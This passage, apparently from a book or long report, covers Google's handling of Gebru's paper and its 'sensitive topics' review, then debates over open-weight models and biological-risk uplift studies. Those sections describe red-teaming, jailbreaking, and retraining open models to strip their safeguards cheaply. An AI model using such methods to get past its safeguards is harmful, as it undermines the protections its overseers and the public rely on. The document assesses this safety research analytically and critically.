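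Gebru had offered to leave later, on terms still to be agreed, but Google ended her employment immediately, partly because of her conduct. That is closer to a dismissal than to an ordinary resignation. According to Fortune (2020), both sides accept that her departure followed a request to withdraw a paper. For anyone judging Google's research, this fact matters more than whether her departure is called a resignation or a dismissal.

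### Dean's objections and the conference's verdict

Dean told staff that the paper "ignored too much relevant research." He said it discussed the environmental impact of large models and raised concerns about bias, but left out later work on making the models more efficient and recent work on reducing bias.

MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) was based on an early draft with 128 references. The draft mentioned several efforts to reduce the size of models and the computation they require, but argued that these were not enough. The magazine also found references to work on measuring bias, but these don't fully answer Dean's complaint that the paper overlooked work on reducing it.

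The figures in the paper depend heavily on efficiency. The 284 tonnes came from a procedure that automatically searches for a good model design. The same researchers estimated about 0.65 tonnes for training one version of BERT, less than 1/400 of that amount. The published paper includes both cases and discusses smaller models that match or beat BERT. However, the authors were still revising it in January 2021, so readers cannot tell from the published text what the draft had left out.

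Dean's objections were reasonable reviewer comments but a weak reason to block the paper. Bender said she was open to adding references, which is how authors usually deal with such complaints. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

Reviewers for the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a leading venue for AI ethics, accepted the paper, and FAccT published it in March 2021. Acceptance is useful evidence that the paper met the field's ordinary standard, but the field is small. Gebru had co-founded FAccT, and both she and Mitchell held posts on its programme committee. Nothing suggests that they influenced the decision, though a sceptic could reasonably want an assessment from reviewers less connected to them.

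The scientific argument continued after the paper was accepted. In January, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2021) published a criticism of the paper, in which he predicted that the controversy would make it very widely read.

The published byline has four names, one of them "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". In slides for a later talk, Bender (2022) credited all seven authors, including Mitchell and three Google researchers missing from the byline: Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. Readers in 2021 therefore could not tell from the byline that current Google staff had helped write a critique of their employer's technology.

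### The "sensitive topics" review

Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) described an extra round of review, which three employees said had started in June. Google's standard review looked for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. The new process also required researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain topics, including face analysis, sentiment analysis, and sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. The list included dozens of other topics, such as China, the oil industry, religion, self-driving vehicles, content recommendation systems, and bias in Google's own services.

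Google's internal explanation was that seemingly harmless projects increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. Reuters also found that managers sometimes intervened late in the process, and in at least three cases asked authors not to cast Google's technology in a negative light. Reuters described changes to three papers.

| Subject of the paper | Before company review | After company review |
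|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content | Concerns about disinformation, unfair results, too little diversity of content and political polarisation; a mention of YouTube | A statement that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content; no mention of Google products |
| Understanding a foreign language | A reference to mistakes made by Google Translate | A softer reference, with a separate mention of fixing inaccurate translations |
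| Models that reveal their training data | A warning that this could infringe copyright or break European privacy law | No discussion of those legal risks |

In feedback on the recommendation paper, a senior manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" but not to hide from the real challenges. The published version did not credit Google researchers, and Reuters could not establish why.

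Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about the paper on training data. The paper kept its main finding, that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Simonite reports that the Google researcher Nicholas Carlini complained internally about lawyers' changes to a paper from the same period, apparently this one. Carlini said the changes played down the problems and removed references to Google's own technology, and he compared them to "Big Brother stepping in."

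Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through this process, so the two stories should be treated separately. Both are evidence that people responsible for products, law or publicity could affect what Google's scientists said about harm. Most of the details come from unnamed employees and internal documents. Google declined to comment, but Dean had said that month that the company supported research on AI ethics and was improving its review process.

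### Sponsors, grants and a reorganised team

Nearly 2,700 Google employees and thousands of outsiders signed a petition in Gebru's support, according to Times Higher Education. They said people could no longer take research integrity at Google for granted. Nine Democratic members of Congress wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to question the company's commitment to preventing harm from AI.

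Some academics refused to review papers from Google, the largest contributor to AI research conferences according to an analysis cited by VentureBeat (2020). Reviewers are unpaid, so the protest was easy to join. But it was an odd way to address a lack of outside scrutiny, because it removed some of what Google's papers still received.

Google suspended Mitchell in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. She had used a script to search her work email for notes on alleged discrimination. The company cited breaches of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential documents and other employees' private data. Her lawyers said that Google fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Her dismissal left the Ethical AI team without either of its leaders. Neither side said she was fired over a paper, so her dismissal is weaker evidence of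 how Google reviewed papers than Gebru's departure is.

A little over a week later, FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship of its 2021 conference. Michael Ekstrand, who helped manage sponsorship, told VentureBeat that keeping Google as a sponsor would not serve the community's interests. But DeepMind, an AI laboratory with the same parent company, was also a sponsor that year, and Ekstrand said that Google could be considered again in 2022 on the same terms as anyone else. In May, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021), three groups that support under-represented researchers, publicly questioned whether to keep accepting Google's sponsorship.

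Luke Stark, who studies how AI affects society at the University of Western Ontario, turned down a $60,000 Google grant. When he applied in December 2020, he saw the Ethical AI team as a strong example of what researchers inside a company could do. Google then lost credibility with him because of how it treated its researchers, regardless of whether their earlier papers were right. Dean conceded in May that Google had suffered a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics.

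Google ended its inquiry in February, and Dean apologized for how he had handled Gebru's exit. Bloomberg reported that the company would start grading executives on diversity goals and hire more human resources staff. Google also put Marian Croak, a vice president who had shown interest in Gebru's paper, in charge of its responsible-AI teams. Dean promised researchers firmer guidance on the company's goals and priorities. A Google source told Simonite that this would require research projects on sensitive or commercial topics to get more input from lawyers, product teams and other in-house experts. Researchers might learn of objections earlier, but the change also gave more influence to the departments whose involvement the critics had opposed.

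### What a veto does to the papers that pass

Suppose Google publishes a study finding that its recommendation system treats users fairly. If managers would have blocked an unfavourable study, outsiders have less reason to believe this one, even if it is entirely correct. One published pass was weaker evidence for the same reason in the earlier calculation with five private tests.

The power to veto papers also affects research that managers never see. Google's sensitive-topics rules applied before a project began, so an unwelcome study might never be done. Researchers also anticipate trouble when they choose topics. Mitchell chose smile detection for her first paper at Google partly because people have positive associations with smiles, and she still had to attend several rounds of meetings with lawyers.

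Company review reduces trust in a favourable paper less when outsiders can check the results. Outsiders could repeat the work on models that reveal training data because it used GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had released by then, but not a study that relied on Google's private records of what people watch on YouTube. A company's power to veto papers can even make an unfavourable paper more believable, since a damaging result that remains after 100 emails with company reviewers is unlikely to have been included to suit the company.

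Bak-Coleman and colleagues list Gebru's case among examples of technology companies suppressing research on harm. The case is unusual because her paper surveyed public studies, so withdrawing it would have hidden no data. But it showed outsiders how Google might treat a critical paper that did contain private data. Mitchell saw this risk at the time and tried to save the paper by telling executives that publishing it would support the claim that Google could police itself.

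Gebru's earlier employer, Microsoft, had handled critical research better than Google did. In 2018, while working there, she and Joy Buolamwini published evidence that face-analysis services from Microsoft and other companies were much less accurate for Black women than for white men. Gebru had given her bosses little warning. A product manager questioned her about the study, and her laboratory then promoted press coverage of it on its homepage. This gave outsiders some reason to think that Microsoft's researchers could report bad news, though one case doesn't prove that the company published everything.

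### Error-checking or suppression

Google's defenders can reply that every employer reviews what its staff publish. Companies have to protect trade secrets and customers' data, and internal reviewers sometimes know about errors that a conference referee would miss. Dean said Google wanted its review to rival that of academic journals, and that the company had approved dozens of earlier papers by the same authors. He also said its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Other Google researchers told Simonite that managers often objected to papers, but that authors could usually get past the objections.

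This reply answers the charge that all company review is censorship, but readers still have less reason to trust the published research. If reviewers look hard for errors in critical papers and approve favourable ones with little scrutiny, the published record will be slanted even when every error they find is real. The 200 papers don't show whether this happened, because nobody outside Google knew how many others it had stopped or how many of the 200 criticised its main products. One employee familiar with the review process said that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising.

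Outsiders could tell error-checking from suppression more easily if they knew who can block a paper, because a scientist with no stake in the product is better placed to judge a paper's quality than a product manager or publicist. They would also want to know whether the standards are written down and apply equally to favourable papers, whether authors see the objections and can answer them, and whether authors can publish elsewhere under their own names after a refusal. The most useful figures would be how many papers the company received, changed and refused, broken down by whether the findings helped or hurt it.

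What is known of Gebru's case looks bad for Google on most of these points. Gebru said that product leaders took part in the decision and that Google ordered the paper withdrawn before discussing any revisions. Le Roux had never seen Google apply the standard that Dean cited. Removing the Google names would have corrected no errors, although a company might honestly want to keep its name off work it considers poor. Google explained the secrecy by saying that managers feared Gebru would circulate their feedback inside the company. Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper, or why.

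Google faced a similar accusation in 2022. TechLife's *Google AI With High-end Atmosphere, Academic Dark "Vanity Fair"*, relaying a New York Times report, says that the company refused to publish a paper by Satrajit Chatterjee and colleagues disputing Google's results on chip design, then dismissed Chatterjee. A Google vice president said that the rebuttal had not met the company's standards, and Dean had said the same about Gebru's paper.

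In April 2021 several founding editors of a new AI ethics journal proposed that industry authors disclose who vetted their work and how, and that companies set up channels for whistle-blowers. Such a disclosure would help readers judge a published paper, but readers would not learn from it which papers the company had refused. A published count of refusals would show how many there were, but it would leave out studies that researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal.

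## Open weights, closed models and the evidence on risk, 2022 to 2026

In March 2023 a language model that Meta had meant to share only with approved researchers leaked, and OpenAI launched GPT-4 without saying how it had built it. After the dispute at Google over what a company's researchers could write, most disputes were about whether anyone outside a company could get access to its models.

Researchers could apply for the weights of Meta's LLaMA model by filling in a form and accepting a non-commercial licence. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) recount in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the weights soon leaked, and that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with concerns about how the company had released them. Meta could ask websites to remove copies, but it could not stop people sharing them directly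 between computers.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* contained many test scores and a system card on the model's risks. It left out the model's size and design, the computing power used, the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety but did not say which reason applied to which detail. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told The Verge that week that safety was not yet as strong a reason as competition. This was close to the pretext problem that Crootof had described after GPT-2, although Sutskever was open about the competitive motive.

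The secrecy also made GPT-4 harder to rebuild. Two students had copied GPT-2 because its paper described roughly how to build it, but the GPT-4 report didn't give enough detail for anyone to do the same. Outsiders could only send GPT-4 questions and read the answers, whereas they could examine LLaMA's weights directly, mostly without Meta's permission.

### What researchers can do with the weights

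Researchers who have a model's weights can rerun the developer's tests, retrain the model, and keep an unchanged copy so they can repeat the tests years later. They can also inspect the numbers the model computes between a question and its answer to work out which parts of the model produce a behaviour. They can do little of this through a hosted service.

Work on open models has also produced evidence about closed ones. Kapoor and colleagues list a 2023 study in which researchers broke the safeguards of open models and showed that the same attacks worked on closed models. The researchers would have had much more trouble finding the attacks without weights to experiment on.

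Research that depends on a hosted model can be disrupted when the company stops supporting it. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would end support for Codex, a system that translates ordinary language into computer code (OpenAI, 2021). AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 computer-science preprints that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. Some may have depended on Codex only slightly, but the count also missed papers that had appeared elsewhere or were still in draft.

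The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) reports that OpenAI advised users to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was supposed to give better results. AI Snake Oil replied that GPT-3.5 was worse than Codex in some settings. Either way, if a researcher repeats a Codex experiment on another model and gets a different answer, the original paper may have been wrong, or the two models may differ.

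After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply to keep using Codex. AI Snake Oil objected that OpenAI alone would decide who got access and that the access would be temporary. OpenAI also kept fixed versions of its newer models, but supported each for only three months. Peer review often takes longer than that, so a referee could be reviewing a paper about a model that was no longer available.

The same problem affects safety claims. Suppose a company reports in January that its hosted model refuses nearly all dangerous requests, and a university group finds in June that it doesn't. The company can answer that the model has changed since January, and the group cannot check whether the original claim was true.

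The European Open Source AI Index, a guide to how open various models are, concludes from the Codex episode that reproducible research needs strictly open models. The episode does not support so strong a conclusion, because an archived copy of the weights, under any licence that allowed research, would have been enough to rerun the Codex papers. Even with the weights, researchers need expensive hardware to run the largest open-weight models, and they do not get the filters that a company runs on its own servers. A test of the weights may therefore reveal little about the safety of the company's service.

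### A safe harbour for outside testers

People who test hosted models often have to break the company's terms of use. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it to, and the terms usually forbid such requests. The company can close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed two voluntary commitments by developers to protect research on their systems, including red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The first, a legal safe harbour, was a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research in the public interest, provided the researchers followed established practices for reporting security flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, was a promise not to close researchers' accounts for doing that research. Similar protections already existed in computer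 security.

The proposal depends on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had each reserved that decision to their sole discretion, and *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* identifies this as the most important thing to change. A company that dislikes a finding has a reason to doubt the researcher's motives, much as Google's managers had a reason to find fault with critical papers. But a company that accepts every claim of good faith will also protect people who want the dangerous answers for themselves. The Partnership on AI had faced the same difficulty when it considered how to warn researchers about fake text. An independent body could settle disputed cases, but it would need funding.

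Developers have since adopted parts of the safe harbour idea. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have paid outsiders who find ways past their safeguards. But when OpenAI offered a bounty in 2025 for getting past its safeguards on biology questions, it accepted only approved applicants and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. These testers need not fear losing their accounts, and the company may fix the flaws they find, but the public learns little because the company controls publication. A full safe harbour would protect researchers whom the company had not chosen and who might publish findings it disliked.

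### How to measure marginal risk

By 2023 critics were warning that open models would help people commit fraud, break into computers, spread disinformation and build biological weapons. Kapoor and colleagues argued that these warnings were hard to assess because critics rarely specified how much open models increased the risk. They proposed that anyone making such a claim should work through six steps based on methods from computer security.

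Their example of sexual images made without the subject's consent shows how the steps work. An analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. In this case, the threat comes mostly from individuals who alter pictures of people they know or of public figures. The analyst then describes the risk that exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them with older techniques. Next, the analyst describes the existing defences, such as a charity that coordinates the removal of known images from large websites.

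The analyst can estimate the marginal risk, the fourth step, only after completing the first three. Open image models such as Stable Diffusion let people with no special skill produce sexual images of a particular person, and users easily got around the models' built-in filters. Kapoor and colleagues found several real cases of harm. In the fifth step, the analyst asks how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. The models run on ordinary laptops, so it is too late to stop their spread, but websites can still remove versions tailored for abuse. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the conclusion.

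Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case but little in the case of software that searches for security flaws, a difference that a general verdict on whether open models are dangerous would have hidden. They judged the added risk from such software to be low because attackers already had automated tools, there was no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models for this purpose, and defenders could use the models too.

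They also applied the steps to seven published studies of misuse and found all but one, a study of child sexual abuse material, incomplete. None of the six incomplete studies was enough to show that open models had increased the risk to society, though that did not make them wrong. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that make, host or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. However, the steps are public, so readers can apply them without trusting the authors.

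The method has limits, some of which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of, and it offers no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release. The result also depends on the baseline. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, each step made the next look less dangerous, and the same can happen across an industry when each company compares its new model with its rivals' last ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

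### What the comparison group changes

Biological weapons became the main test of this approach because the possible harm is so large and several groups ran experiments with human participants. The experiments made different comparisons, so they support different claims.

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, recruited 17 people, from complete beginners to graduate students in biology. The participants posed as terrorists who wanted a dangerous virus, and most stated their intentions openly. They questioned two versions of Llama 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA. The ordinary version nearly always refused, while a version that developers had retrained to remove its safeguards nearly always tried to help. In the one to three hours available, nobody gathered everything they would have needed, though one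 person came very close.

Gopal and colleagues deliberately made the requests openly malicious. They reasoned that a future model with excellent safeguards would refuse such requests, as the ordinary version of Llama 2 did. They therefore expected the altered version to show what people could get from a future model after removing its safeguards. Removing Llama 2's safeguards had cost about $200, whereas training the model had cost several million dollars.

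The experiment supports the claim that people can cheaply strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. It doesn't show that the altered model was more useful than a search engine, because no group worked with the internet alone. Participants could also search the web during the exercise, which makes the model's own contribution harder to isolate.

| Step | Assessment | What the study offered |
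|---|---|---|
| Threat | Clear | Untrained people obtaining a virus that could cause a pandemic |
| Existing risk | Absent | No account of what such people could do without language models |
| Existing defences | Partial | Some obstacles, but not controls on buying materials |
| Marginal risk | Absent | No comparison with information already on the internet |
| Ease of defence | Absent | Proposals for legal liability and insurance, without evidence that they would work |
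| Uncertainty and assumptions | Absent | No analysis of how future models or online information might change the result |

Gopal and colleagues could fairly answer that they were warning about future models, and that no comparison made in 2023 could settle what those models would add. But their conclusion is then a forecast, and they state it in their abstract with more confidence than evidence from 17 people could justify.

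Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), working for RAND, an American research institute, compared attack plans made with and without chatbots in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They gave 12 teams of three researchers seven weeks to plan an attack in one of four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot. Experts in biology and security scored the plans on a nine-point scale. The internet-only plans averaged 3.52 and the chatbot plans 3.30, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). None of the 12 plans was good enough to carry out.

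Mouton and colleagues concluded that the chatbots of summer 2023 could not help plan such an attack. The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Their statistics imply a margin of error of about one point in either direction, so the chatbots could have noticeably helped or hindered the teams. Team scores ranged from 1.98 to 5.11, and who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. An extra team of people skilled at jailbreaking, which means wording requests to get past a model's safeguards, got the highest score, 5.24. The researchers credited this to the team's careful reading of scientific papers. But fewer experts scored its plan, and they skipped the group discussion that lowered the other teams' scores.

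One of the chatbots also refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web. The RAND result therefore partly reflects safeguards, which someone with the weights could remove. A decision about releasing weights depends on how a model without safeguards compares with the internet alone, which neither experiment tested.

In January 2024, OpenAI published its own experiment, in which 100 participants used either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Like RAND, it found no statistically significant benefit. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, points out that the OpenAI result would have been significant without a statistical correction. A similar correction decided whether the study of Facebook and the 2020 election had found a significant effect. Such corrections make false alarms less likely but real effects easier to miss, which is a questionable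 tradeoff when the possible effect is a biological attack.

Later experiments used the same kind of comparison group, but their results varied widely with the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. A laboratory trial published the same month found a much smaller benefit.

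### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. The participants worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The only training participants received covered safety and how to use a language model. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used the models.

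The participants attempted five tasks. The main measure was how many finished the three core tasks, which together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a type of virus common in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) finished all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The companies' safety filters were switched off, so the trial came closer than RAND's to the comparison that matters for open weights, even though the models were closed.

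So few people finished that the main result is very uncertain. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial assuming that about 40% of people would succeed with the models and 19% without. At the low rates they saw, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

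Suppose a reader thought beforehand that the models were as likely to double the odds as to make no difference. The trial would miss a doubling 64% of the time, and it would correctly find nothing about 95% of the time if there were no effect. After the null result, the reader should still put the chance of a doubling at

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 0.40

or 40%. The trial had a better chance, 73%, of detecting a tripling of the odds. The same reasoning would reduce a 50% belief in a tripling to about 22%. "No significant difference" is therefore a fair summary of the main result, but "language models don't help" is not.

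The partial results point to some benefit. People with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of those without the models. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so its result deserves less weight than the one they had planned to report.

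The gap between 1.4 in the laboratory and 4.16 at a computer suggests that written tests overstate novices' practical abilities. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, which novices were poorly equipped to notice. A high score on a biology test therefore does not show that a model would help a beginner in a laboratory.

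Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute the reassuring reading in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security by relying too heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly can't learn from written instructions. Their counterexample is a Norwegian extremist who taught himself the chemistry to make a bomb. RAND published this argument less than two years after its own study found no significant benefit from chatbots. The extremist's case shows that a determined person can learn difficult techniques alone, but it involved chemistry rather than biology and doesn't show how much a language model would add.

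The trial was also out of date when it appeared. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do, because both the models and their users were improving. The trial will be hard to repeat for the same reason that the Codex papers were hard to check. The models belonged to companies that regularly replace them, and two new ones came out during the trial.

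One of the trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models. The Forum also had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. The researchers say that funders were consulted but had no authority over the design. They also registered their plans in advance, so readers can check whether they reported the outcome they had promised. These precautions make the trial much easier to trust than an unregistered company test, even though the board could in principle have blocked publication.

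### DeepSeek-R1 goes through peer review

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The licence let anyone use and alter it. Eight referees then reviewed a paper about R1 for *Nature*, which published it with their reports in September 2025. The journal presented R1 as the first major language model to go through peer review.

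In response to referees, DeepSeek added information that its original preprint on R1 had lacked. The referees had complained that the preprint included too little about safety, so DeepSeek added a section on how it had tested R1 and how the model compared with rivals. To address the concern that R1's training data had included the test questions, DeepSeek described its precautions and added results from tests published after R1's release. It also gave more detail about the training data and toned down descriptions that made the model sound human.

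OpenAI had suspected DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that it had not deliberately copied OpenAI's reasoning examples, though text from other AI systems on the web could have entered its data. The referees could not confirm this because DeepSeek had not released the data. Independent replication gave its account some support. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the eight referees, told *Nature* that he couldn't be certain either, but that other laboratories had got good results with a similar method without using OpenAI's answers.

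The authors rated R1 alone as moderately safe, about level with an OpenAI model from 2024, and rated it much safer when combined with a system that screens requests and answers. DeepSeek can run that system on its own service, but somebody who downloads R1 can leave it out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* uses R1 to illustrate why a comparison on release day cannot settle how much harm will follow. If jailbreaks still work, better reasoning makes the resulting advice more practical. Further training can also weaken the safeguards.

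The review also came eight months after the release, by which time people had downloaded R1 millions of times. The referees could improve the paper but had no say over whether DeepSeek should publish the weights, so their review could not have prevented a dangerous release. It did make the claims about R1 better founded than those about most rival models, whose makers had not submitted their reports to a journal.

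### OpenAI tests the worst case for gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss in August 2025, along with a study of their risks. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's researchers imitated what someone trying to misuse the models might do. They retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in breaking into computers, then tested the altered versions against other models.

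The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "high" risk level in both fields. Compared with existing open-weight models, the altered model might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but not enough to advance the frontier much. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the models.

OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss was a large improvement on the list of fears that accompanied GPT-2. OpenAI tested the models with their safeguards removed, used a stated baseline and invited outside experts to comment on the method. But it also chose the tests, did the retraining and decided what counted as a small enough increase in risk. Outsiders can repeat parts of the work because they have the weights, but a university group would struggle to match OpenAI's effort, and if it failed to make gpt-oss more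 dangerous, the reason may just be its smaller budget.

The study measured how well models performed on tests and did not observe novices using them in a laboratory. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that such scores overstate what beginners could achieve, but this is less reassuring about trained biologists, who are better able to spot a model's mistakes. The study's comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models also depends on which models were already available. If a rival had released a more dangerous model the week before, an unchanged gpt-oss would have looked safer.

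### Meta closes its best model and opens a smaller one

After the LLaMA leak, Meta deliberately published the weights of its later Llama models. In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued that open models should be safer than closed ones because more people could examine them. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark, a closed model, as the successor to Llama.

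The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta turned to closed models after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. On 10 August 2026 the company partly reversed that decision by releasing Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model small enough to run on a personal computer. Zuckerberg called Meta a strong supporter of open source and promised to release the weights of a larger model, Muse Spark 1.2, soon. He also complained that American developers faced more restrictions on training data than their foreign rivals. Chinese companies were offering capable open-weight models at low prices, so Meta had commercial reasons for releasing open weights again, as it had for turning to closed models.

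Zuckerberg's 2024 safety argument would have applied just as well to Muse Spark as to Llama. If a company drops a safety practice when its market position changes, outsiders have reason to treat the practice as a business decision, whatever the company says at the time. The weights that Meta has released are still just as useful for checking its claims.

Business Today's *Meta unveils Muse Glimmer, a lightweight AI model* reports that Meta trained Muse Glimmer mainly on the outputs of the larger Muse Spark, a technique called distillation. Researchers who find a bias or a weakness in Muse Glimmer can study it in detail, but they can't tell whether it came from Muse Spark without access to that model too. Meta also evaluated Muse Glimmer's safety itself, using its own framework, but outsiders can at least run other tests because they have the weights.

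OpenAI had made a similar choice in 2025, when it opened gpt-oss and kept its most capable models closed. When companies do this, outsiders can check the less capable models most thoroughly, although those models matter least. If outsiders find that gpt-oss or Muse Glimmer is as safe as its maker said, this is some evidence that the company tests its models honestly and competently, but little evidence about whether its larger model is safe.

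### Open weights and hidden data

Companies often call a model "open" or "open source" when they have published only its weights. Open-source software comes with source code that people can read, change and use to rebuild the program. Nobody can rebuild a language model from its weights alone, because they are the product of training, and the training data and code may still be secret. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, objected when Meta called Llama 2 open source, because its licence restricted some uses. In 2024 the initiative published a definition for AI that requires detailed information about the training data, though not necessarily the data itself.

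Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers need to see a model's training data to tell whether the model exaggerates the biases in it. Researchers also need the data to check whether it included the test questions. A model that has memorised the answers will score well whatever its real ability, and running the test again on the downloaded weights will reproduce the misleading score. Meta described Muse Glimmer's data as a mix of synthetic and organic material in more than 100 languages, which is too vague to allow either check.

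A few developers have released much more. The groups behind the language models BLOOM and Pythia said they aimed to provide access to data and other research materials, which let researchers study how a model's behaviour develops during training. Large companies have reasons to keep their data private, including competition, personal information and the risk of copyright lawsuits. Models released this openly are usually less capable than the ones whose safety people argue about.

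The objection is right about the label but goes too far if it treats open weights as a sham. With the weights, researchers can check claims about what a model does. They can rerun tests, remove safeguards and look inside the model without its training data, but they usually can't check claims about what it learned from. Developers of open models tended to disclose more than their closed rivals in 2023, according to one transparency index. Describing exactly what a company has released would settle most of the argument.

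### Releases that cannot be undone

The strongest reason to withhold weights is that a developer cannot recall them after release. If a company discovers that its hosted model helps people make weapons, it can change the model, add a filter or shut the service down, but it can do none of this to copies of released weights that people already hold. Gopal and colleagues note that within two days of the release of a smaller Llama 2 model, versions without safeguards had appeared. Later users can also add training, tools and better methods that the developer never tested.

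Defenders of open models reply that hosted models are less secure than this comparison implies. People jailbreak them, and some companies let customers retrain them in ways that can damage the safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues therefore advise against assuming that a closed release is safe, and recommend examining how well its defences work. That is sound advice, but the two kinds of release still aren't equal, because a company that hosts its model can quickly repair a weak filter and watch for customers who misuse the service.

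Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, so it requires stronger evidence beforehand. Suppose a risk study has a 5% chance of missing a serious danger. If the model is hosted, the harm lasts until the company notices and acts, whereas an open-weight model can keep enabling harm until something better replaces it or society finds a defence. The same study might therefore be strong enough to justify hosting a model but too weak to justify releasing its weights.

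But permanence also makes open weights valuable to a sceptic. OpenAI could withdraw Codex from researchers who depended on it, and a company can close a critic's account, but Meta cannot cut off someone who has a copy of Llama. However, outsiders can do their most thorough checks of a developer's claim that its weights are safe to publish only after the weights are out, when the developer can no longer withdraw them if they prove dangerous.

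A developer could first give the weights to a few trusted researchers, but when Meta tried something similar with LLaMA, the weights leaked. It could instead let researchers inspect and retrain the model on the developer's computers, without taking a copy. This would lower the risk of a leak and let outsiders test the model before the developer made a final decision on release. But the developer would again control who gets access, for how long and possibly what they may publish.

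## Company money, data and co-authors in academic research, 2021 to 2026

Academics who study a model on its developer's computers can do only what the developer permits. Social media researchers have worked under similar conditions for years, because the platforms hold most of the data on what users see and do. Google, Meta and Microsoft are important in both fields, so disputes over social media research are a useful guide to what may happen in AI. Google ordered Gebru to withdraw a paper, but these disputes show how a company can influence university research without giving such an order.

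### Influence without fraud

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how companies can slant a whole field even if every researcher in it works honestly. One way is to fund questions that are worth asking but distract from the product. Coca-Cola, for example, has funded extensive research on the link between inactivity and obesity, which draws attention away from sugar. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted studies of labels and other "nudges" to discourage users from sharing undesirable posts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that such work makes misinformation look more like a problem with users than with platform design.

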